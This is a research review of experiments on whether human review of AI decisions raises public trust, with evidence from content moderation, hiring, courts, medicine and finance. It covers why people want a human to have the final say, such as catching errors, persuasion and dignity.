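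The adviser's mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again. Correction by the AI didn't significantly reduce that loss, and it didn't raise trust in the AI. The drop was smallest when the AI checked automatically, but the experiment was too small to tell a modest benefit from chance. Kim and colleagues also collected ratings only at the end, comparing people who saw an error with people who didn't.

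If people judge classifiers in the same way, a human reviewer could correct every wrong decision without restoring any of the trust the classifier lost by making a mistake. People may not judge them that way, since participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies held mistakes against a model more than against a person. Each error the reviewer catches also reminds people that the classifier makes mistakes.

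## Why do people want a human to have the final say?

If correcting a classifier's mistakes doesn't restore trust in it, people may want a human involved for other reasons. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* lists several: a human may catch errors, weigh individual circumstances, explain the decision, answer for it if it goes wrong, or be open to persuasion. Some people also think that being judged by a person is a matter of dignity, however accurate the machine is. Only some of these reasons still hold if reviewers make decisions worse.

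### Catching errors

People who want a human mainly to catch errors should care more about having one when the classifier makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 US job seekers, who each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision and what an applicant could do about it, and they wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

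| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
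| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers valued a human decision about as much as a two-thirds cut in wrongful rejections. But they did not value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes. An appeal has three times as many wrongful rejections to correct at a 30% error rate as at 10%, yet its effect on people's choices changed by less than three points. The effect of having a human involved in the decision was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted a human to catch errors, the effect should have grown with the error rate. Instead it fell at 30%, although that drop was not significant in a second statistical model.

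If AI screens applicants first, the human sees only those it lets through and can't reverse a wrongful rejection. Job seekers still valued this arrangement about 90% as much as the one in which a human can see every applicant. Some of them may have missed the difference, since the arrangement was described only as "AI screens applicants first, human decides".

The job seekers did care about errors. Perhaps they doubted that an employer with such a bad classifier would handle appeals well, so a higher error rate made an appeal more necessary but less likely to succeed. They also chose between hypothetical systems in which an appeal took no time or effort. Still, if they wanted appeals only to catch errors, they should have valued an appeal at least a little more when the error rate was higher.

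### Weighing individual circumstances

People may accept that a classifier is accurate on average and still worry that their own case is an exception. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) calls this concern "uniqueness neglect". In its experiments, people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human one, and put a lower price on it. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

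The last result fits the demand for a human to have the final say. But describing the care as personalised also removed the resistance, so giving a human that role isn't the only way to address this worry.

Accuracy can also outweigh the worry. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either human or automated, on a scale from 1 to 7, where a score above 4 meant that they preferred the second. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that when the second provider was automated and performed better, average scores ranged from 4.64 to 5.97. On average, participants preferred the better machine, but less strongly than they preferred a better human.

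Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They pointed to another of their experiments, in which participants chose between providers that varied in type, accuracy (81% to 87%) and cost ($20 to $60). The type of provider mattered most, accuracy nearly as much, and cost far less, though a wider range of accuracy would probably have changed that order. The average score for an automated provider was −29.78, but the standard deviation was 52.23, so a sizeable minority probably preferred the machine.

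People have this concern outside medicine too. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, participants thought that algorithmic decision-making reduced flexibility and compassion. Flexibility can make decisions more or less accurate, depending on whether the reviewer has a good reason for overriding the classifier.

### Persuading the reviewer

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) asked why people generally want a human, rather than another algorithm, to review an algorithm's decision. They theorise that people want control over the process because it improves their chance of a favourable outcome, and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm.

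In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them exert influence and ensured understanding. The link with desire for control is only a correlation, and people who want control may differ from others in many ways, but it suggests a motive that has little to do with accuracy. For example, a borrower who can't afford a loan may still hope to talk a reviewer into approving it, even though approval would be a mistake.

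Other evidence suggests that people want control more than they want a human. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes research by Schaap and colleagues in which human and computer decision-makers were presented in the same way, and people preferred whichever gave them the best results or the most control. *What's the Appeal?* (2022), an experiment by Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, looked at how rejected borrowers wanted a lender to review the decision. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who did it. That is compatible with the 2023 result, because someone can prefer a human reviewer and still choose a quick review by an algorithm over waiting months for a person.

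A human reviewer gives people little control if they can't reach one. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had trouble doing so. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that they never got a response.

### Explanation and responsibility

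Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to challenge certain fully automated decisions, to obtain human intervention and to express their point of view. In 2019, Australia's government proposed an AI ethics framework with contestability as a separate principle, and asked for comments. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed contestability. Most came from companies and academics, so they are a poor guide to public opinion.

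Many submissions described an explanation as necessary for contesting a decision, since a person who doesn't know why a lender refused her can't tell whether she has grounds for a challenge. But the explanation doesn't have to come from a human. In the hiring experiment, an explanation made job seekers more likely to choose a system even when AI decided alone. A human reviewer can explain a decision only if he knows why the classifier reached it, and In-Mind warns that patients may believe a doctor can explain a diagnosis that the doctor understands no better than they do.

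People may also want someone to hold responsible. The evidence for this is mostly argument, and none of the experiments above varied who would take the blame. In one submission, a group of academics wanted accountability to fall on the people or institutions "with the power to do something about the problem". A reviewer working through a queue rarely has that power, because she can reverse a decision but can't retrain the classifier or switch it off.

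Australia's "robo-debt" scheme shows that review can correct individual decisions without fixing the system that makes them. For four years, the government used an automated system that compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people debt notices. People could challenge a notice before a tribunal, which overturned some debts. But many people never contested theirs, and the system kept running. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action.

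Some submissions asked for human review, and two academics wanted it even where a human had already made the final decision with AI's help. Few submissions considered any alternative to the complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts that already review human decisions. Lyons and colleagues suggest that some of this preference may come from familiarity, or from "humanity-fetishism", a tendency to treat human decision-makers as special. They also mention having a trusted third party's algorithm check whether the original algorithm followed its rules. That might catch errors quickly, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all.

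### Dignity

One submission, from Anand Tamboli of KNEWRON Technologies, stated, "All individuals have the right to a final determination made by a person". On this view, letting a machine decide alone wrongs the person being judged, even when the decision is correct, because it treats her as a data point.

Research on human procedures gives this view some support. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which people thought a procedure was fairer if they could have their say, even when it was too late to change the decision. Neither error-catching nor persuasion can explain that result. But the study concerned being heard, not being judged by a human, so it doesn't show whether being heard by a chatbot would have had the same effect.

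Ten studies reported by the Rotterdam School of Management come closer. Participants learned that an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected their application, such as for a loan or a membership, and then rated the company. People who were accepted reacted less positively if an algorithm had made the decision. Who decided made less difference to people who were rejected. An accepted applicant has no error to correct and nobody to persuade, so something else must explain her reaction. Perhaps approval means more from a person, but that may not be quite the same as dignity. Someone who felt degraded by a machine's judgement might be expected to mind it more after a rejection.

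The evidence from workplaces is only correlational. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* links evaluation by algorithms to job satisfaction mainly through employees' sense that the organisation dehumanises them, and less through workload. The study didn't test whether human oversight would help.

Not everyone finds the argument from dignity convincing. The University of Queensland's Centre for Policy Futures argued in its submission that the basis of a decision and the ability to appeal it matter more than whether a person or an algorithm made it.

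### If reviewers add errors

Whether reviewers improve a classifier's decisions is a separate question, but a bad answer to it would not affect all of these reasons equally.

| Reason for wanting a human | What it requires of the reviewer | Does it hold if review makes decisions less accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Corrects more mistakes than she adds | No |
| Weighing circumstances | Recognises real exceptions | No, unless being heard matters in itself |
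| Persuasion | Listens and can change the decision | Yes |
| Explanation | Knows why the classifier decided as it did | Yes |
| Responsibility | Has the authority to answer for the decision | Yes |
| Dignity | Gives the case real attention | Yes |

Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified applicants. A reviewer with the final say reverses four of those rejections but rejects seven qualified applicants whom the classifier would have accepted, raising the total to 13. An applicant who wanted a human only to catch errors should prefer the classifier alone. Someone who believes that people should be judged by people can accept the three extra wrongful rejections and still want the reviewer, because the higher error count doesn't refute her principle.

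Appeals are different, because an incompetent reviewer can't make things worse for an applicant who has already been rejected. She has good reason to appeal even if reviewers make more mistakes than the classifier, as long as there is some chance that they will reverse the decision. If reviewers are too lenient, other people suffer, for instance when a moderator restores a post that really was harmful.

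A reviewer who approves everything without looking undermines nearly every reason in the table. She doesn't catch errors, can't be persuaded and can't explain the decision. A two-second glance also seems unlikely to respect anyone's dignity. Evidence of overreliance therefore threatens the case for human review more broadly than evidence that reviewers sometimes overrule a correct output.

Polls rarely separate these motives. Even people who accepted Quinnipiac's premise that the AI was more accurate could have wanted a human to catch its errors. A pollster could ask people to assume that adding a human makes the results worse. Those who still wanted one would have a reason other than accuracy.

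### People who would rather have the machine

In some experiments, most people choose the algorithm. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports that survey takers chose it 52.2% of the time, though their choice depended on how it performed. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), an American law review article, also found that consumers preferred an algorithm in a range of situations, particularly when it offered a practical advantage. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision fully.

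People's prospects can affect whether they prefer a human or an algorithm. Liu and Häubl (2024) found that strong applicants chose more universities that used algorithms to evaluate applications than weak applicants did (1.78 on average, against 1.28). Strong applicants need a reviewer's flexibility less and may lose out if the reviewer uses it to favour someone else.

Students in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* thought AI graded more fairly than teachers, partly because they saw it as more transparent. They seem to have believed the reverse of the usual argument, which is that a human can explain what a machine can't. They may have been wrong about how transparent the AI was, just as patients may be wrong about what a doctor can explain.

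Distrust of other people can also make a machine more attractive. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to for guidance in 30 situations. Students chose an adult 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time. They tended to choose AI for factual questions and humans for social and moral ones. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI. The sample was small, and asking a chatbot for advice is different from being judged by a classifier.

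Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, found a similar pattern in content moderation. They showed 676 Americans a social media post and told them whether AI, a human or both had flagged it as hate speech or suicidal content (Penn State, *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*). People who distrusted others trusted AI's classification more, apparently because they thought of machines as accurate, objective and free of ideological bias. Conservatives also trusted AI moderation more, which the researchers suggest may come from distrust of the media and social media companies.

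Experienced technology users trusted AI moderators less because they believed machines miss the nuances of human language. A notice that a human moderator had checked a decision might therefore reassure these users but put off people who expect human moderators to be biased.

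## Do users trust content moderation more when a human checks the classifier?

In most experiments, people don't trust a moderation decision more when told that a human took part in it. They trust it more when they agree with it, and they trust some kinds of human moderator more than others. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they concern people's views of earlier systems. They changed only who had supposedly made the decision, so they tested the effect of telling people about human involvement rather than the effect of human review itself.

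### AI, a human, or both

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, tested human involvement most directly. As in their work on distrust, 676 people learned that AI, a human or both had judged a post. The 18 versions of the task also varied whether the post had been flagged or left alone. Each type of moderator had its own avatar, and some versions showed both avatars together. People who saw both could tell that a human took part, but not whether that human checked the AI's output or had the final say.

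On average, people in Molina and Sundar's study trusted the AI as much as the human. They trusted the system more when AI and a human decided together, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a research review by Unitary, a company that sells AI moderation. The effect may be small, since Unitary doesn't say how much more they trusted it, and Molina and Sundar don't mention the result in their abstract.

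According to the abstract, trust rose when people could give the algorithm feedback. Some versions listed the words behind the decision, and some of those also let participants add their own. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that people who added words trusted the AI as much as they trusted a human editor. This fits people's wish for control, which a platform can partly satisfy without employing a reviewer.

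Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, also compared AI, human and joint moderation. Their 478 participants judged decisions to remove hate speech, and some of the decisions came with an explanation. Overall, people found the decisions equally trustworthy and were equally willing to accept them, whoever made them. With about 160 people per type of moderator, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

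Wang and Kim found that when a decision came with an explanation, people trusted joint decisions by a human and AI more than decisions by a human alone, and this trust made them more willing to accept the decisions. Because the comparison was with a human moderator, the result shows a benefit from adding AI to a human and doesn't support adding human review to AI. The effect appeared for hate speech against Muslims but not against gay people. Wang and Kim had no obvious reason to expect that difference, and it may be due to chance.

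*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants saw an offensive post and then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either an algorithm called ModerHate or a member of the platform's moderation team (named John in the American version), but never both working together.

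Trust averaged 5.27 out of 7. When the post was profane and the notice gave no reason for the removal, people trusted the human 0.07 points less than the algorithm, which is within the margin of error of about 0.18. Giving a specific reason shifted the comparison by 0.24 points in the human's favour. Without a reason, people rated the algorithm's removals as more transparent than the human's (4.90 against 4.66 out of 7), perhaps because they assumed software follows fixed rules.

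If people trust a human moderator no more than a classifier, a human who checks the classifier may not add much trust. People could still trust the combination more than either alone if they think humans and machines make up for each other's weaknesses.

### Impartial, but blind to nuance

Many people credit machines and humans with different strengths. Molina and Sundar call the belief that machines are more accurate the "positive machine heuristic" and the belief that they miss nuance the "negative machine heuristic". An AI label raises trust among people who think of a machine's accuracy and lowers it among people who think of the nuance it misses. If both reactions are about equally common, average trust hardly changes, even though the label has affected many people.

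In an article from Penn State, Molina suggests stressing human involvement to people with a low opinion of machines, and the AI's accuracy to people with a high opinion of them. That might raise trust in both groups, but a platform could do it without improving its moderation decisions.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) found both beliefs among 93 American Facebook users. Participants first judged decisions by an algorithm, a paid contractor, a panel of experts and a jury of users, then named the most and least trustworthy of the four and the most and least impartial. Some gave more than one answer.

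| Moderator | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but slightly more called it the least trustworthy than the most trustworthy. Half of those who trusted it least said it lacked human qualities of thought. One wrote that algorithms can't navigate the "complexities and subtleties" of human communication.

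Pan and colleagues didn't include an algorithm with human oversight among their four moderators, so their study is thin evidence for Unitary's conclusion that people saw the algorithm as more legitimate when humans oversaw it. The idea came up in written answers. Of the 28 people who trusted the algorithm most, about three made their trust conditional on checks and balances, and about two on being able to appeal to a human.

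If people think machines miss nuance, they should care most about human involvement in ambiguous cases. Ozanne and colleagues tested this in 2022 on a simulated social media platform. According to Unitary, 397 people created accounts, wrote posts and logged in at least twice a day for two days. Each day they saw a moderated comment. Some read that "our automated system has flagged this comment as harassment", some that other users had flagged it, and some only that it had been flagged. The humans in the experiment were therefore ordinary users reporting comments, not reviewers checking a classifier.

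Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that people trusted all three sources about equally when the comment was clearly harassment. When the comment was ambiguous, they were more likely to question the AI's decision and whether the system acted in users' interests. Unitary adds that people trusted the automated system about as much as the unnamed source, so a platform would have gained little trust by not disclosing its classifier.

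Gonçalves and colleagues expected a similar pattern, since recognising hate speech usually takes more context than recognising a swear word. But the human moderator had no significant advantage for hate speech. The two results are compatible because the researchers deliberately picked posts that were plainly hateful or plainly profane, and the algorithm was right about both, so participants had little reason to want a human's judgement.

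People seem to want human review most for posts they have doubts about. Sending a reviewer the posts that the classifier labels with low confidence would meet that demand if these are the same posts, which may not be the case for satire.

These beliefs may have changed. Participants in 2020 or 2022 probably pictured software that searches for banned words, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may no longer believe that machines can't recognize tone. Researchers would need to repeat the experiments to find out.

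### Which human?

The type of human moderator made a clearer difference than whether a human was involved at all. Pan and colleagues chose nine real Facebook posts that divided opinion, on subjects such as racism and vaccination, and showed each participant four of them. They randomly assigned whether a post had stayed up or come down, and which of the four moderators had supposedly made the decision.

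For each decision, participants answered five questions, including whether they trusted the moderator and whether Facebook should keep using it. Pan and colleagues added the answers into a score for perceived legitimacy, meaning how far people accept a moderator's authority. The score could range from 5 to 25 and averaged 17.7. The expert panel scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 points higher than the jury. On the trust question alone, the panel scored about 0.3 points higher than the algorithm on a five-point scale.

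Participants read that the panel had six experts in content moderation, human rights and digital rights, while the jury had six randomly selected Facebook users who had received training. Both groups had deliberated by video and reached a unanimous decision. Since they worked in the same way, the panel's lead over the jury probably comes from its expertise. Participants' comments support this. A quarter of them mentioned the experts' training or knowledge, while 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views.

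The paid contractor scored 0.78 points higher than the algorithm, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This comparison is the most relevant to human review on large platforms, where the person who checks a classifier is usually a paid moderator. About a quarter of participants thought a contractor would be biased because one person was deciding alone, and a quarter thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda.

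A platform could respond by having several reviewers look at each post, or by telling users that it already does, but it could not convene six experts on a video call for every post. Pan and colleagues suggest that a panel could instead write the guidelines and hear the most controversial appeals. The experiment doesn't show whether this would make people trust ordinary decisions more, because its experts had supposedly decided the case in question.

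### Agreement with the decision

Before participants saw each decision, Pan and colleagues asked them whether the post should come down. How legitimate participants rated the decision depended far more on whether it matched their answer than on who had made it. The legitimacy score rose by 1.87 points for each step towards agreement on a five-point scale. A decision that someone strongly supported therefore scored about 7.4 points higher than one they strongly opposed, a difference four times the expert panel's lead over the algorithm.

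Whether people agreed with the decision also mattered most in *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?*, an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. It made little difference whether the moderator was an algorithm, a human, a government agency or a civil society organisation. Being able to contest a decision also had little effect by itself, but it did matter for algorithmic decisions. People saw algorithmic decisions they could contest as the most legitimate when they agreed with them, and as much less legitimate when they didn't, so a right of appeal didn't soften the reaction to an unwelcome decision. Perhaps it reminded people that the decision could have gone the other way.

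This makes it risky to apply the results to people whose own posts are removed. The participants in these experiments were mostly, if not entirely, onlookers, and Gonçalves and colleagues warn against generalising from onlookers to people who have been moderated themselves. An onlooker may well agree with a removal, but the post's author usually doesn't, and so starts from the lower end of that 7.4-point range. Telling the author that a human confirmed the removal may then do little for their trust, or even reduce it, because they can no longer hope that a person would have decided differently. If the reviewer restores the post, the author gets both human review and the outcome they wanted, so a researcher would have to separate the two effects.

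An experiment could separate the effect of human review from the effect of getting a post back. It would remove participants' own posts, then independently vary whether a human or an algorithm reviews the removal and whether the post is restored. If participants trusted the process more with a human reviewer even when the post stayed down, a favourable outcome couldn't explain the difference.

### When a reviewer overrules the classifier

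Outside experiments, a human reviewer sometimes changes the classifier's decision, and users may like the new decision less. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how software, professional moderators and users judged the same ten real comments from AOL's website. The comments covered violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing someone's private information).

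OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, uses software to make the first decision. The software either publishes a comment and sends it to a professional to check, or holds the comment until a professional approves it. The professional has the final say. OpenWeb later showed the comments to 863 registered users, without revealing either decision, and asked them whether each one should stay on the site.

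Users voted to keep a comment 66% of the time. The software had published seven of the ten comments, and the professionals allowed five. Users' votes matched the software's decision in 65% of cases and the professionals' in 54%. Individually, 523 users agreed more often with the software, 118 more often with the professionals, and 222 equally with both.

The professionals overruled the software on four comments. They took down three that it had published, although 58%, 67% and 78% of users wanted to keep them. They also approved one that it had held, on which users split almost evenly. In this small set, human review mostly moved decisions away from what users wanted.

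The software was not especially good at predicting users' votes, though. A rule that left every comment up would have matched 66% of them, slightly more than the software did. Both users and the software tended to leave comments up. Users sometimes disagreed with both the software and the professionals. In one case, 56% of users wanted to keep a personal attack that both had rejected.

The votes also don't show that the professionals were wrong. Professionals have to enforce the publisher's rules and consider legal risks, while users saw each comment without the conversation around it. In 35% of their votes to keep a comment, users said it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. They and the professionals may often have agreed that a comment was toxic but disagreed about how much toxicity a website should tolerate.

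Barnoy measured agreement rather than trust, but Pan and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how large a loss the disagreement might cause. Giving professionals the final say reduced agreement with users by about 10 percentage points. If each switch from agreement to disagreement lowered the score by the full 7.4 points, the average loss would be about 0.8 points per decision. That is roughly the size of the paid contractor's uncertain lead over the algorithm, so unpopular decisions could cancel out any gain from the human label. This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the two studies involved different people and posts, and few people feel strongly enough about every comment to produce the full loss.

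OpenWeb's professionals mostly removed comments that the software had let through. Human review could have the opposite effect on a platform where the classifier removes too much, because a reviewer who restored harmless posts would bring decisions closer to what users want. Even then, users could credit the reviewer only if the platform told them which posts she had restored.

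## Does human review raise trust in medical, public and financial decisions?

People often react more strongly to a human's involvement in medicine, the courts and banking than in content moderation. Human review raises trust in some experiments, but in others it makes no difference or even lowers it. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from what researchers compare the reviewed system with.

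In-Mind describes two hypothetical hospitals that plan treatments with an AI tool called DocBot. At AutoMedica, DocBot works alone, while at BetterTogether doctors review its plans and can change them. If a third hospital had doctors who planned treatments without AI, a patient might trust BetterTogether more than AutoMedica but less than the third hospital. A researcher who compared BetterTogether only with AutoMedica would then correctly conclude that human review raises trust, while one who compared it only with the third hospital would correctly conclude that people distrust medical AI even under a doctor's supervision.

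Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe how much they would trust documents about clinical trials. For documents written by AI without human review, 43.4% had "some" or "a lot" of trust, compared with 74.7% for AI with human review and 85.6% for humans without AI. Review therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between AI alone and humans alone.

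Fear of mistakes doesn't fully explain these answers. Two thirds of the patients (66.9%) agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images", so at least 23% of the sample must have agreed with this and still had little or no trust in a document that no human had reviewed.

Each patient rated all three arrangements in the same questionnaire, which draws attention to whether a human is involved. In most of the experiments below, each participant saw only one arrangement, and the effect of review was often smaller.

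### Adding a human to AI

*The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (Naomi Aoki, 2021) reports an online experiment on a public service, nursing care planning. People trusted AI-aided care plans more when they read an assurance that humans remained in the decision loop than when they didn't. Some people who read no assurance may have imagined full automation, and others a care manager using software, so this baseline is less clear-cut than AI alone.

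The largest of these experiments concern courts. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority. People thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. This gap disappeared when a human had the final say over the algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely scrutinised it.

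The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because human review reassures people only as much as they trust the reviewer, and some groups have less confidence in judges. The experiments measured perceived fairness, and people can think a procedure is fair without expecting it to reach the right answer.

Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, compared four kinds of decision in a survey experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary. Participants trusted medical diagnoses, hiring decisions and transport decisions more when a human was involved than when an AI system made them. Financial investments were the exception, perhaps because people see investing as a matter of calculation. Using AI reduced trust less among people who understood it well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality.

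Participants in the Hungarian experiment were told that the automated decisions were "supported by" AI, so some may have pictured a person making the final decision in both groups. That would have made the difference between the groups smaller.

### Adding AI to a human

A doctor who uses AI usually looks worse when compared with a doctor who works without it. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, told 1,762 Americans about "Doctor M", a doctor with average experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's intention to seek help from Doctor M averaged 0.63 when they read that the doctor didn't use AI, 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.34 when they read that the doctor used it moderately, and about 0.30 when they read that the doctor used it extensively.

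Most of the drop came from the doctor using AI at all, and how much the doctor used it made little further difference. People also trusted the doctor less, both as a person and as a professional. But the description gave ChatGPT as an example of the AI and didn't say whether the doctor checked its output, so some participants may have pictured a doctor typing their symptoms into a chatbot and copying the answer.

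In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI for diagnosis as less trustworthy (3.62, compared with 3.88 in the control group). Trust was almost as low (3.66) when doctors used AI only for administration, so fear of a wrong diagnosis can't be the only reason. Perhaps people assume that a doctor who uses AI will pay them less attention.

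### When a doctor's review makes no difference

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) compared the label "human with AI" with both baselines, a human doctor and an AI. Participants read four short exchanges between a patient and a digital health platform, about stopping smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, and only the label differed. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited and checked them, so "human with AI" was the only accurate label.

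In the first experiment, 1,050 people rated answers labelled "human" as more reliable than those labelled "AI", by 0.28 standard deviations, and those labelled "human with AI", by 0.29. Ratings for the two labels that mentioned AI did not differ significantly. The pattern was the same for empathy. With 350 people per label, the experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, so mentioning a doctor's involvement alongside AI probably did little or nothing to raise ratings.

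A second experiment showed the same pattern among 1,230 people representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice under either label that mentioned AI. But they were judging answers to someone else's questions, and might react differently to advice about their own health.

In experiments by Reis and colleagues, people preferred advice from a human alone, but adding a human to AI made no measurable difference. In-Mind cites these experiments as evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but the results don't support that.

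Human supervision did even worse in *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), published in *Psychology and Marketing*. Participants read identical investment research attributed to a human, a "black-box" AI, a human-supervised AI or a "glass-box" AI. The human-supervised AI had the lowest credibility. The differences were small, so the result is better evidence that supervision didn't raise credibility than that it seriously lowered it.

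The advice itself may matter more than any label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found a nurse's advice more credible than AI advice, but whether the advice was intuitive made a bigger difference than its source. Social media users similarly judged a moderation decision mainly by whether they agreed with it.

### Who seems to be in charge

The human's role may explain why some of these arrangements raise trust and others don't. In the first experiment in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 299 people judged a hospital whose care had injured a patient. Average blame for the hospital was 5.80 when AI had worked alone, 5.10 when a doctor and AI had worked together, and 4.67 when a doctor had worked alone. Both differences were statistically significant, so the combination again fell between AI alone and a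 doctor alone.

Cambridge Judge Business School's website describes a second experiment, with 602 people, that distinguished three ways for a doctor to work with AI. Higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of taking action.

| Arrangement | Blame for hospital | Filing a complaint | Taking legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI does the main task under a doctor's limited oversight | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
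| AI produces an output and a doctor reviews it or builds on it | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Doctor makes an independent assessment and integrates AI's input | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

The third row is closest to ordinary human review. People blamed the hospital slightly less in that case than when AI worked alone, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). They blamed it significantly less when the doctor also made an independent assessment, about as little as when the doctor worked without AI. People were reacting to an injury the doctor had failed to prevent, and they might think better of an ordinary review that had caught the error.

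In another pair of German experiments, trust depended on when the doctor looked at the AI's diagnosis. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine four visits to an eye doctor who always made the final diagnosis. In the second experiment, with 570 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.17 out of 7 without AI. It fell to 4.87 when the doctor looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis alongside the scans. When the doctor reached a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, trust averaged 5.35, which was not significantly different from the average without AI.

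Participants' comments suggest why. Many feared that doctors would rely too much on the AI, and saw an independent first opinion as protection against this. One wanted the doctor to "not be primed by the AI's suggestion". Participants were also comfortable with AI that only highlighted features in the images. This kind of AI raised trust to about 5.5 in this experiment, but made no significant difference in the first one, which had 489 people.

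The order in which the doctor and the AI judge can reassure patients only if they notice it. The second experiment excluded 108 of its 850 respondents because they failed a question about whether the doctor had judged first. The participants' average age was 25, and many were students.

These studies suggest that people respond better when a human seems to make the decision with AI's help than when AI makes it and a human checks it. In both Aoki's assurance and the court experiments, humans remained the decision-makers. But in Reis and colleagues' second experiment, participants learned that a doctor reviewed the platform's answers, which "may be supplemented or revised if necessary". Reis and colleagues note that a clear assurance about who decides has raised trust elsewhere.

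This explanation is a guess, because the studies differ in country, subject and outcome. To test it, a researcher could describe the same work to two randomly assigned groups, once as "AI decided and a doctor reviewed it" and once as "a doctor decided after consulting AI". If the second group reported more trust, a hospital could gain trust by rewording a notice, without changing how carefully its doctors check the work.

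### "Someone competent reviewed this work"

The second experiment in *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* examined five signals through which a source might affect credibility. The most important was "perceived oversight adequacy", the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it". The human-supervised AI may have done so badly partly because the word "supervised" implies that the AI needs watching without giving readers a reason to think the supervisor is competent.

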